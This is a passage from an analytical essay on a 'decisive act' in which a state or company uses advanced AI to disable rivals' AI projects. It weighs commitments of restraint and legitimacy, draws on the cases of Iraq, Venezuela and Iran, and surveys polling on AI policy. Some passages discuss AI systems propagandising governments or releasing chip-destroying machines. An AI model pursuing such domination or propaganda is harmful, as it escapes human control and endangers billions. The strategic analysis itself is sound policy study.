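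The leader cannot prove its sincerity by giving up something valuable straight away, which is called a *sunk cost*. Suppose war would mean a loss of 10 for the leader, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid a war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war also lets it dominate others later. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive government would therefore also be too large for the restrained one. *Installment costs*, which the leader bears later whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

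*Reducible costs*, which the leader pays at the start but recovers by behaving well, are more promising. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. This would work even if nobody disapproved of the attack. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than dominating others, and a country powerful enough to dominate others might be able to take the chips back by force.

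*Foreclosure guarantees* go further by making domination impossible rather than expensive. The United States could build only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. The difficulties are severe:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- Rivals would have to verify the systems they knew about and also satisfy themselves that no secret ones existed.
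- An AI that passed every test could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons.
- It could also help to build a successor without the guarantee.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. They admit that these ideas are speculative and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

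A more ordinary measure would be to give Congress a stronger role before any first strike. This would let opponents object in time and make it politically harder for a president to break a promise of restraint. But the law's wording would matter. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an attack carried out by AI in one night might meet neither condition.

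Patell and Guest doubt that the fear of a bad reputation would restrain a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited. Foreign governments usually punish each other in later dealings, but a dominant country might not need to deal with them. A bad reputation would still do some harm, because it is better to be a rich and admired country than a hated one, but they think this harm would probably be too small to restrain the country by itself.

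Losing legitimacy abroad could slow an actor's preparations for a decisive act or expose them to opposition, but it is unlikely to change the final decision. Reputation matters less once the actor no longer needs chips, money and allies from other countries.

Rivals are less likely to attack if they remain uncertain whether they will be dominated. Patell and Guest point out that a promise of restraint only has to bring the chance of domination, as rivals see it, below the level at which they would attack. The promise also may not have to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up.

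### Fear without illegitimacy

The predictions of these models do not depend on whether the leader has a right to build the AI. An elected government with the full support of its legislature could frighten rivals as much as a company acting alone. It might frighten them more, because a vote to fund the project would show that the country was determined to finish it. Rivals also fear accidents, and a project authorised by the United Nations could still lose control of its AI. A mandate can also mean little to a state that was outvoted, as the Soviet Union's response to the Baruch Plan shows.

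Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be fast, secret and without public input, which would undermine America's "normative authority" for building it. This may well be true, but Chinese military planners would have the same reasons to attack even if it were false.

Legitimacy can still affect a rival's decision through each term in the formula. If courts or legislators can block an attack by the leader, domination becomes less likely. If the rival has some control over the project, as it might in an international one, it has less to lose from the project's success. And if other countries regard the project as properly authorised, they may punish anyone who attacks it, which makes war worse for the rival. Only this last effect depends on whether people believe the leader has the right to decide. The other two come from real limits on the leader's power, which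 would reassure a rival even if nobody thought the leader legitimate.

There is little evidence about how large the effect of belief is. Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers thought a trailing state would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty already protected other states' autonomy. This suggests prior agreement affects whether attackers think they are in the right. But such a treaty would also make the trailing state safer, so we cannot tell from the game whether states attack because they feel justified or because they are afraid. The players were also not risking a real war.

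Partners' reactions are better evidence of the effect of legitimacy than rivals' reactions, because partners have less reason to fear that the leader will attack them. If an ally expected to benefit from a project but stopped supplying it with chip-making equipment, the ally might be objecting to who had made the decision. It could also be acting out of fear, since its factories and data centres would also be targets if the project's rivals turned to sabotage.

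## Resistance and lost cooperation after an act

Suppose a developer avoids sabotage and destroys the world's AI chips. A commenter on Critch's earlier essay expected governments to treat the developer as an enemy and rebuild the chips, and asked what it was supposed to do next. In the commenter's view, the developer would need an AI that could defeat every country's armed forces, or governments would destroy it and go on racing with less trust than before. The developer would then have to become a government itself, or take over or persuade the existing ones. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to make safe than one that people could trust with any task. This doubt undermines the main attraction of a decisive act, which is that it is supposed to need only a limited AI.

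Others replied that destroying chips would not count as a pivotal act unless it also kept people from making new ones. One suggested that an AI could use propaganda to persuade governments, or release microscopic machines that went on destroying chips for years. The commenter thought such propaganda would amount to taking over the world's governments, and expected people to design chips that the machines did not recognise. The commenter thought running copies of human researchers on computers was more promising, but would still need quite a general AI.

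The objection is strongest against a company, because the police could arrest its staff. A nuclear-armed government could deter most attacks on itself, but it would still have to stop other countries from rebuilding.

### What has to continue

Even a small chance of rebuilding adds up. Suppose that twenty countries could restart a dangerous project, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so undetected in any year. The chance that none of them does so in ten years is about 13%. If inspections cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance rises to 82%. A lasting result therefore depends on what other governments do year after year, in at least four areas:

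- **Chip supply.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. Dutch and Taiwanese help would make a ban far easier to enforce, but an attack on chip factories would do much of its damage in Taiwan.
- **Inspections.** Somebody has to look inside data centres on other countries' territory, and satellites cannot see what a computer is running.
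- **Trade.** The actor needs imports like anyone else, and access to its market is one of the few rewards it can offer for compliance.
- **Bases and intelligence.** Finding and disabling a hidden project on another continent is easier with local help.

Two Israeli attacks on nuclear reactors had very different aftermaths. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq responded with a much larger secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor. Few governments objected, and Syria never rebuilt it. These cases fit the idea that condemned acts meet more resistance, but Syria was also less able to rebuild because it had relied on North Korean help and soon had a civil war.

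Bombing can also reduce what the attacker knows. After Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran let international inspectors into the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. Iran had a military reason to refuse, since inspectors' findings might help its enemies choose targets, so the refusal does not show that legitimacy mattered. But the attackers knew less about the programme than before, and eight months later they were at war with Iran again.

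### The Turkish vote of 2003

The American invasion of Iraq is a useful test because the United States was certain to win the battle but had no Security Council resolution authorising the war. American planners wanted to attack from Turkey in the north as well as from Kuwait in the south. The Congressional Research Service report *Iraq* describes how the Turkish government asked parliament to let in 62,000 American troops. In return, the United States offered $6 billion in aid, part of which could have supported $24 billion in loan guarantees.

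On 1 March 2003, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against it and 19 abstained. Some deputies left the chamber and told reporters it had passed, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. But the constitution required a majority of the 533 deputies present, which was 267, so the motion failed by three votes.

Legitimacy was part of the debate. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former chief judge, held that the constitution allowed foreign troops only with "international legitimacy", which required a new UN resolution. The Congressional Research Service lists many other reasons for the result. Deputies feared that the war would create an independent Kurdish state in Iraq, and some did not want to help attack fellow Muslims. The army had declined to back the motion publicly. The ruling party also let its members vote as they liked, and 99 of them voted against it. The motion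 failed by only three votes, so any of several changes, such as a UN resolution or stricter party discipline, might have changed the result.

The refusal disrupted the American plan. Ships carrying equipment for the 4th Infantry Division had been waiting off the Turkish coast for days, as DW's *Turkish Leadership Weighs Second Vote on U.S. Troops* reported. By mid-March, The Christian Science Monitor's *Turkey ponders 11th-hour approval of US troop presence* judged that even a new vote would come too late for that division. On 20 March, parliament did let American warplanes fly over Turkey, by 332 votes to 202, according to RFE/RL (2003). The United States instead dropped about a thousand paratroopers into northern Iraq and sent the division to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq after Baghdad had fallen.

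Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued in 2005 that the later insurgency would have been weaker if the division had attacked from the north, because fewer of Saddam Hussein's men would have escaped. He may have been right, but the explanation was also convenient for him, since critics blamed him for sending too few troops.

A comparison of the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq gives some support to the view that legitimacy brings cooperation. In 1991, the United States had Security Council authority to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It could bomb Iraq from Turkish territory, and other countries paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003, the United States paid for most of the war itself. But countries also had other reasons to help in 1991, since Iraq had just conquered a neighbour, and the largest contributors, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, were paying for their own defence.

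The missing mandate also gave governments an easy excuse. In July 2003, India turned down an American request for about 17,000 soldiers to help occupy Iraq, saying it could consider sending them under an explicit UN mandate. In October the Security Council authorised a multinational force, but India still sent no soldiers.

American troops took Baghdad in three weeks but stayed in Iraq until December 2011. Almost 4,500 of them died, the great majority during the occupation rather than the invasion. Iraqis fought them for many reasons, including anger at foreign rule and the occupation authority's decision to dissolve the army, which left hundreds of thousands of armed men without jobs. UN authorisation might have brought in more foreign troops, but it would not have given those men their jobs back.

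### Counterbalancing or ordinary interests

The opposition to the war started a debate about how states respond to a power they cannot match. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers had begun to use international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American policy without challenging American forces directly. Pape called this "soft balancing" and warned that it could turn into hard balancing, with rival alliances and military build-ups, if the United States went on attacking countries without international support.

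Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, replied that nobody had ruled out more ordinary explanations. They argued that an action counts as balancing only if a state would not have taken it against a less powerful United States. They compared the theory with four alternatives: economic interest, regional security, disagreement about the policy itself, and domestic politics.

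Other explanations accounted better for the opposition over Iraq. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was losing an election campaign in 2002 and needed to win back left-wing voters who opposed the war. Russia had oil contracts and debts worth about $20 billion at stake in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and it kept cooperating with the United States on intelligence and arms control throughout the dispute. In Turkey, the party leaders decided to support the Americans but lost control of their own deputies. Brooks and Wohlforth also concluded that Turkey's refusal had not made the invasion less effective, although nobody could have known this beforehand.

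*Soft Balancing in Turkish Foreign Policy* argues the opposite, that Turkey's refusal was part of a strategy to gain influence over the United States by denying it territory. This is hard to believe, because the Turkish government had asked parliament to agree.

Schröder's position also counts against the claim about legitimacy. He said that Germany would not support an attack even if the Security Council approved it, so a resolution would not have won him over. Legitimacy could have played a larger part in the other cases. Brooks and Wohlforth treat domestic politics as an alternative explanation to balancing, but voters may oppose a war partly because no recognised body has authorised it. Their evidence weakens the idea that other states resisted because they feared American power, but it does not separate voters' dislike of the war from their view of who had the right to start it.

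The debate over soft balancing has continued for two decades. In *Soft balancing in the regions*, Paul, He and Wivel (2025) answer the charge that it is just everyday diplomatic friction. They define it as a concerted effort to blunt and delegitimise a threatening state's policies, but concede that scholars still disagree about what counts. They also cite an older success, which Friedman and Long describe in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*. Between 1898 and 1936, Latin American governments campaigned for rules against American military intervention, and US policy changed for at least two decades. An actor that has to spend a long time keeping others from building AI could face a similar campaign, but the Latin American one took more than thirty years to succeed.

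Pape's prediction of hard balancing did not come true among America's allies, who are still in the alliance. This is only weak evidence about how countries would respond to a decisive act with AI, because invading Iraq did not threaten France or Germany, whereas an actor that disabled every other country's AI would be claiming permanent superiority over all of them.

### Venezuela, where little resistance followed

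On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed sites around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Neither Congress nor the UN Security Council had authorised the raid. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain issued a joint statement rejecting it, and the UN secretary-general called it a dangerous precedent. Argentina's president welcomed the raid. None of the critics forced the United States to reverse the result.

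Some partners had already withheld help. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American attacks on them were illegal. But the Dominican Republic let American aircraft use an air base and its main airport, and Trinidad and Tobago opened its airports too. The United States also had its own bases in Puerto Rico and a fleet offshore, so it did not need help from the governments that objected.

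The reaction inside Venezuela is more relevant to what happens after a decisive act. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of the government still in place, and within weeks she had agreed to supply oil to the United States and open the oil industry further to private companies. Many Venezuelans believed that Maduro had stolen the 2024 election, so few were willing to fight for his return. His officials could keep their posts if they cooperated and had reason to expect another attack if they refused. In Iraq, by contrast, the Americans had dismissed the officials who ran the country.

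An actor could copy the approach used in Venezuela by leaving foreign governments in power and demanding only that they give up dangerous AI projects. This possibility is a serious objection to the view that resistance would undo a decisive act. But Venezuela is a weak country that could not strike back, and the demands on it were mostly about oil. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and they might see giving up advanced AI as accepting permanent inferiority.

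### Who refused to help in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 needed more help from allies, and more of them refused. Spain condemned the attack and barred the Americans from using the jointly operated bases at Rota and Morón for it. Fifteen American aircraft left the bases, and at least seven landed at Ramstein in Germany, according to ARY News' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain (WYSU, 2026). By the end of March, Spain had also closed its airspace. Italy refused to let American aircraft bound for the Middle East land at a base in Sicily. Kington (2026), in *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*, explains that existing agreements did not cover the war, so the flights would have needed parliament's approval.

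Britain at first refused to let American forces use its bases, but on 1 March it allowed their use for what Prime Minister Keir Starmer called "collective self-defence". *Operation Epic Fury and the US military presence in Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, links the reversal to Iranian strikes on a British base in Cyprus. The war's authorisation had not changed. From 6 March, American bombers flew from England to attack Iran.

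The European refusals were mostly an inconvenience. OSW estimates that forces moved from Europe made up about a fifth of the American total in the Middle East, and that the vast majority came directly from the United States. Refuelling aircraft in Portugal, Germany and elsewhere kept supplies moving. Even Spain contributed indirectly, since three of the five American destroyers based at Rota were helping to defend Israel.

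Saudi Arabia's refusal in May had a much larger effect. During a ceasefire, Trump announced on social media that the US Navy would escort merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed. Saudi Arabia then barred the US from using Prince Sultan Air Base and Saudi airspace. Trump halted the operation within about 36 hours because of the refusal, according to an NBC News report relayed by bne IntelliNews in *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (2026). In public, he cited progress in talks with Iran. Kuwait also refused the use of its bases, according to New Lines Magazine.

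Spain and Saudi Arabia differ mainly in that the Americans could do without Spain but not without Saudi Arabia. An act that needs fifty people fails if any one of them refuses, but an air force looking for a base needs only one willing host. If five countries could each provide the base, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing, all five refuse only 17% of the time. If only one country could provide it, the chance of failure is 70%.

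*How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes Saudi Arabia's refusal to fear of Iranian retaliation, which has little to do with who had the right to decide. It does note, however, that Trump had apparently not consulted his partners. Saudi Arabia reportedly restored access once the operation had stopped. CSIS expects the partnership to survive because no other country could supply the air defences that the kingdom needs. Fear of Iran therefore also explains why the refusal was short.

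Spain's refusal was more clearly a matter of principle, and it did Spain less harm than Trump's threats suggested it would. The European Union negotiates trade as a bloc, so it is hard to punish one member alone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the arrangements for bases in Europe would have to be re-examined (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Hegseth was still complaining about them in June (South China Morning Post, *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases*, 2026). Yet by August the United States was paying to fit more bombers into Morón, one of the bases it had been unable to use (Altman and Trevithick, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*, 2026). The Americans needed Spain too much to leave, so the two countries kept cooperating despite Spain's refusal and American anger about it.

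The most damaging resistance came from Iran itself. It fired missiles at American bases and neighbouring states, and its blockade of the strait caused a global fuel crisis that was still unresolved in early December. Iran would presumably have fought just as hard if the Security Council had authorised the attack. Fuel prices also mattered in the United States, where commentators partly blamed the war for the Republicans' loss of control of Congress. That loss did not come until November, eight months after the first strikes.

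### Resistance by populations

Ordinary people can also make an outcome unworkable. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or gain independence. They reported that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They argued that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, including people whose work the government needs, and that soldiers are less willing to shoot at nonviolent protesters.

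These figures overstate how often resistance works. The data include only campaigns that had attracted at least 1,000 people, so movements that governments crushed at the start do not count as failures. Nonviolent campaigns may also begin more often where a government already looks weak. Their advantage was large against domestic governments but only slight against foreign occupiers, who depend less on the protesters. A foreign actor that enforced a ban on AI from a distance would depend on them even less.

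Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that about 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Chenoweth also thought that movements relied too much on street protests, which are quick to organise online, and too little on strikes, which deprive a government of something it needs. Governments had also adapted, for example by using social media to spread propaganda and identify organisers.

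Recent mass protests have had different outcomes. In September 2025, Nepal's prime minister resigned on the second day of mass protests against corruption and a ban on social media. A few months later, Iranian forces killed thousands of protesters, and the government survived both the protests and the war that followed. The Iranian government was deeply unpopular, but it still had enough armed men who would obey it.

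A decisive act might not provoke a mass movement. People risk their lives over hunger, corruption and stolen elections, but many might not mind if somebody shut down distant data centres. AI companies and governments would lose the most, and though they are few, they are much better able to rebuild in secret than a crowd of protesters.

### When resistance hurts the actor

Resistance is most likely to undo an act when people have little to lose by refusing, enough of them refuse at once, and the actor still needs something from them. Spain had fairly little to lose by refusing, but the Americans had other bases. Saudi Arabia had something the Americans could not replace. The officials who stayed on in Caracas had something the Americans wanted, but they could have been killed for refusing.

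Legitimacy can affect the consequences of refusing to help. A government that refuses to support an unauthorised act can often cite a legal obstacle, such as the limits of Italy's agreements on American bases, which makes it harder for allies to punish the refusal. When an act has wide approval, the same refusal looks like desertion. This effect is probably real but modest, since Britain and Saudi Arabia both changed course when their own security was at stake.

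A public ruling that an act was illegal may help countries coordinate their resistance. If only one country refuses to cooperate with the actor, it loses the actor's favour and achieves little, so each would rather leave refusing to others. After a public ruling, every government knows that the others also have grounds to refuse, much as officials do after a court ruling. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution against themselves. Resistance to an act by any of them would have to form around another body, such as the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, or around an alliance of the countries that had lost their AI.

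What the actor needs from others depends on geography, technology and how much upkeep the result requires, not on legitimacy. Today, a ban on AI chips would need a great deal of help from a few countries, and a Dutch government that withdrew its help would have influence closer to Saudi Arabia's than to Spain's. It would have little influence over an actor whose AI could build chipmaking machines and carry out inspections worldwide without Dutch help. It might also have little time, because rebuilding a leading chip factory takes years, and by then the actor might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

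## What the public wants from AI policy and how far it binds governments

Whether a government helps enforce a ban on AI chips may depend partly on its voters. In 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down and wanted the government to set safety rules. They agreed much less about who should be in charge, and pollsters have rarely asked them about using force against AI projects. Congress has not passed a law to regulate the most advanced systems, so public opinion has so far done little to restrain the companies or the president.

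### Slower development, with rules

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 63%, from a February survey. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Fewer people than in the AP-NORC poll called the pace about right or too slow, but about as many called it too fast, so the worry about speed probably doesn't come from people guessing. Other polls found lower figures. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported one in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

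People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked Americans to choose among four options for what the country's AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

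Superintelligence draws more opposition. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

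Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both progressives, announced on 3 September a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% were in favour and 25% opposed, with 63% in favour even among Republicans.

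There are several reasons to be cautious about the 68%. Common Dreams names the pollster but not who commissioned the poll, and clients can influence the wording. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so some supporters may have wanted only one of them. The results also came out two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, which PBS News covered on 23 September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly, including any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This could arguably cover AI that people already use, not just a machine that outsmarts everyone at nearly everything.

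### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on what pollsters offer instead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) demonstrates this with a survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June. The institute favours regulation, but its results are awkward for anyone who claims that the public wants a halt. Voters had to choose between a ban and one alternative at a time:

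| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban |
|---|---|
| More powerful AI systems with no regulation | 63% |
| More powerful AI systems with mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| A local data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| A local data centre with mandatory safeguards | 38% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Respondents tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, so this figure is probably too high. Depending on the question cited, a campaigner could truthfully report 82%, 63% or 21% support for some kind of halt from this one survey.

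Support for rules varies much less. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% in the AI Policy Institute's survey. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### No agreement on who should decide

Most of these questions measure support for a policy rather than perceived legitimacy. When pollsters ask who should decide, they find weaker support for everyone who might claim that right.

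The public trusts AI companies least. Quinnipiac found that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none at all. A company that carried out a decisive act would therefore start with very little public trust. Trust in politicians is not much higher. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 52% said the federal government should lead on regulation, 15% said the states should and a third were not sure. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, had found the same pattern in a Fox News poll, with broad support for caution but little agreement on who should regulate.

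Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Advocates of a decisive act are mainly trying to prevent harm by autonomous agents, but an actor who used a powerful AI to disable everyone else's might look very much like someone using AI to harm humanity.

### Opinion outside the United States

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the best international evidence on regulation, a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied independently on three features: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the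 researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. The gaps on the other two features were only about three percentage points. Preferences appear weaker with this method than in ordinary polls, partly because people have to weigh several things at once.

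The average also conceals national differences that are a problem for international agreements. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, and in China it could have been due to chance. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their governments matter most to a joint process. Across all seven countries, however, people favoured international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI at work or in policing. A joint process might therefore win more support if governments presented it as arms control.

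Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy does not match what citizens want, especially in the United States, and argue that rules closer to public preferences would probably increase compliance. They didn't test the claim about compliance, and research on ordinary law-breaking suggests that any effect would be small.

### What people might think of force

None of these questions is about whether a government or company should disable other people's AI projects by force or sabotage. Someone who wants American companies to slow down might welcome an attack on a Chinese data centre because it would remove the reason to hurry, or might be horrified by it. Three surveys on related subjects give some idea of how people might respond.

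In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in nine countries about military AI. Respondents did not object strongly to it, except for fully autonomous killing. Support was highest among those who expected AI to bring benefits, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. So were people who saw AI as risky, contrary to the researchers' prediction. One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it. If so, warnings about superintelligence might make the public more willing to let its government use AI against a rival. However, the survey shows only that seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use tend to go together, and it included no questions about attacks on AI developers.

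Research on nuclear programmes is closer to the question. In a 2010 experiment described in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans about a country that would soon have nuclear weapons. About half supported a preventive strike if the country was not a democracy, and support was about 11 points lower if it was. However, respondents were considering a weapon that everybody recognises as dangerous, and they might not see a data centre that way.

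People also support joint enforcement, at least for weapons. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents first read arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The arguments against included the risk that enemies would use such weapons anyway. Afterwards, 74% favoured the treaty, down from 81% in 2024, and support hardly differed between political parties. This result deserves more weight than most because respondents had read the case against the treaty.

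A survey measuring support for a decisive act directly would need to vary who carried it out, who had approved it, how many people it might kill and how certain experts were of the danger. Without those details, even a large majority for "stopping dangerous AI" would be weak evidence that people would accept a particular attack.

### Risk without consent

Some opponents of superintelligence argue that nobody should build it without the public's agreement. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In Bryson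 Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the institute, just under two-thirds wanted developers to wait until they had proved that advanced AI was safe.

The statement requires public buy-in as well as safety, so even if every expert agreed that a superintelligence was safe, its developers would still need the public's permission to build it. An actor who secretly built one to stop everyone else from doing so would therefore violate the statement before using it, however careful the engineers were.

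Supporters of this requirement argue that developers expose everyone to a danger that few people have agreed to. Some of their evidence comes from the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

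People expose each other to risks without asking, and usually nobody objects. Aeroplanes, for example, fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Air travel probably passes this test, because the danger to people on the ground is tiny, regulators enforce strict rules, and most of those people benefit from flights. It clearly rules out a few companies taking a 10% chance of extinction under no comparable rules.

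The argument can also support a decisive act. If developers are endangering people who never agreed to it, stopping them looks like defending others. Someone who takes a gun from a person playing Russian roulette with a stranger doesn't need the gunman's permission. But defence of others normally has to be necessary and proportionate, and it must not put bystanders in similar danger. An actor who used a barely tested AI to attack a nuclear-armed state's data centres would also be imposing a risk on billions of people without their consent.

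Critics of the statement have two good replies. First, polls don't establish consent, because respondents have often thought about the subject for only a few minutes and can give opposite answers when the question offers a different alternative. Second, the statement doesn't specify whose agreement counts or how to measure it. India and China, where people cared least about putting safety first, together have about a third of the world's population, so a global vote might go differently from an American one. If AI becomes good enough at persuasion, even an enthusiastic majority might not establish consent.

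This reply weakens claims that the public has already voted for a ban. It doesn't help developers much, because they have no better evidence of public consent. If weak evidence of consent counts against imposing a ban, it also counts against exposing the public to a risk of extinction.

The other reply is that a halt also harms people who were not asked. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, and poor countries could lose years of economic growth. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A delay that allowed real progress on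 safety could easily be worth it for anyone who puts that chance near 10%, but no delay could be for anyone who puts it below 0.7%.

This calculation compares numbers of lives and does not address consent. No available option has everybody's agreement, so requiring unanimity would forbid both building superintelligence and banning it. People can reasonably demand a fair way of deciding, and a ban that later voters can lift leaves more opportunity for a fair decision than extinction or a permanent monopoly on AI would.

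### A president who refused to slow down

By September 2026, even some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump pushed back out of concern that China would gain an advantage. At the end of the month he held a summit with the heads of leading AI companies, but no federal regulation followed.

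Most voters did not share Trump's priorities. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Given a direct choice in the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Ortutay and Sanders put disapproval of Trump's handling of AI at 67%. But Trump cannot run for a third term, so voters have lost their main way to punish him.

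Congress had not acted either. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of adults, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported in May that 77% of registered voters considered federal action extremely or very urgent. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), however, 67% thought the government probably or certainly would not act to make sure people use AI appropriately.

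Voters could respond only indirectly in the November midterm elections. Data centres were a prominent issue in several major races. In Michigan, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for the House partly by appealing to fears about data centres, and called for a pause in AI development. The Republicans lost control of Congress, but fuel prices and the war with Iran also hurt them, and voters had barely distinguished between the parties on AI, so the result was not a clear mandate for any particular AI policy. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and it would need two-thirds of both chambers to override Trump's veto.

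Money also affects how politicians respond to opinion. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Both sums are large for a congressional race.

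### How closely policy follows opinion

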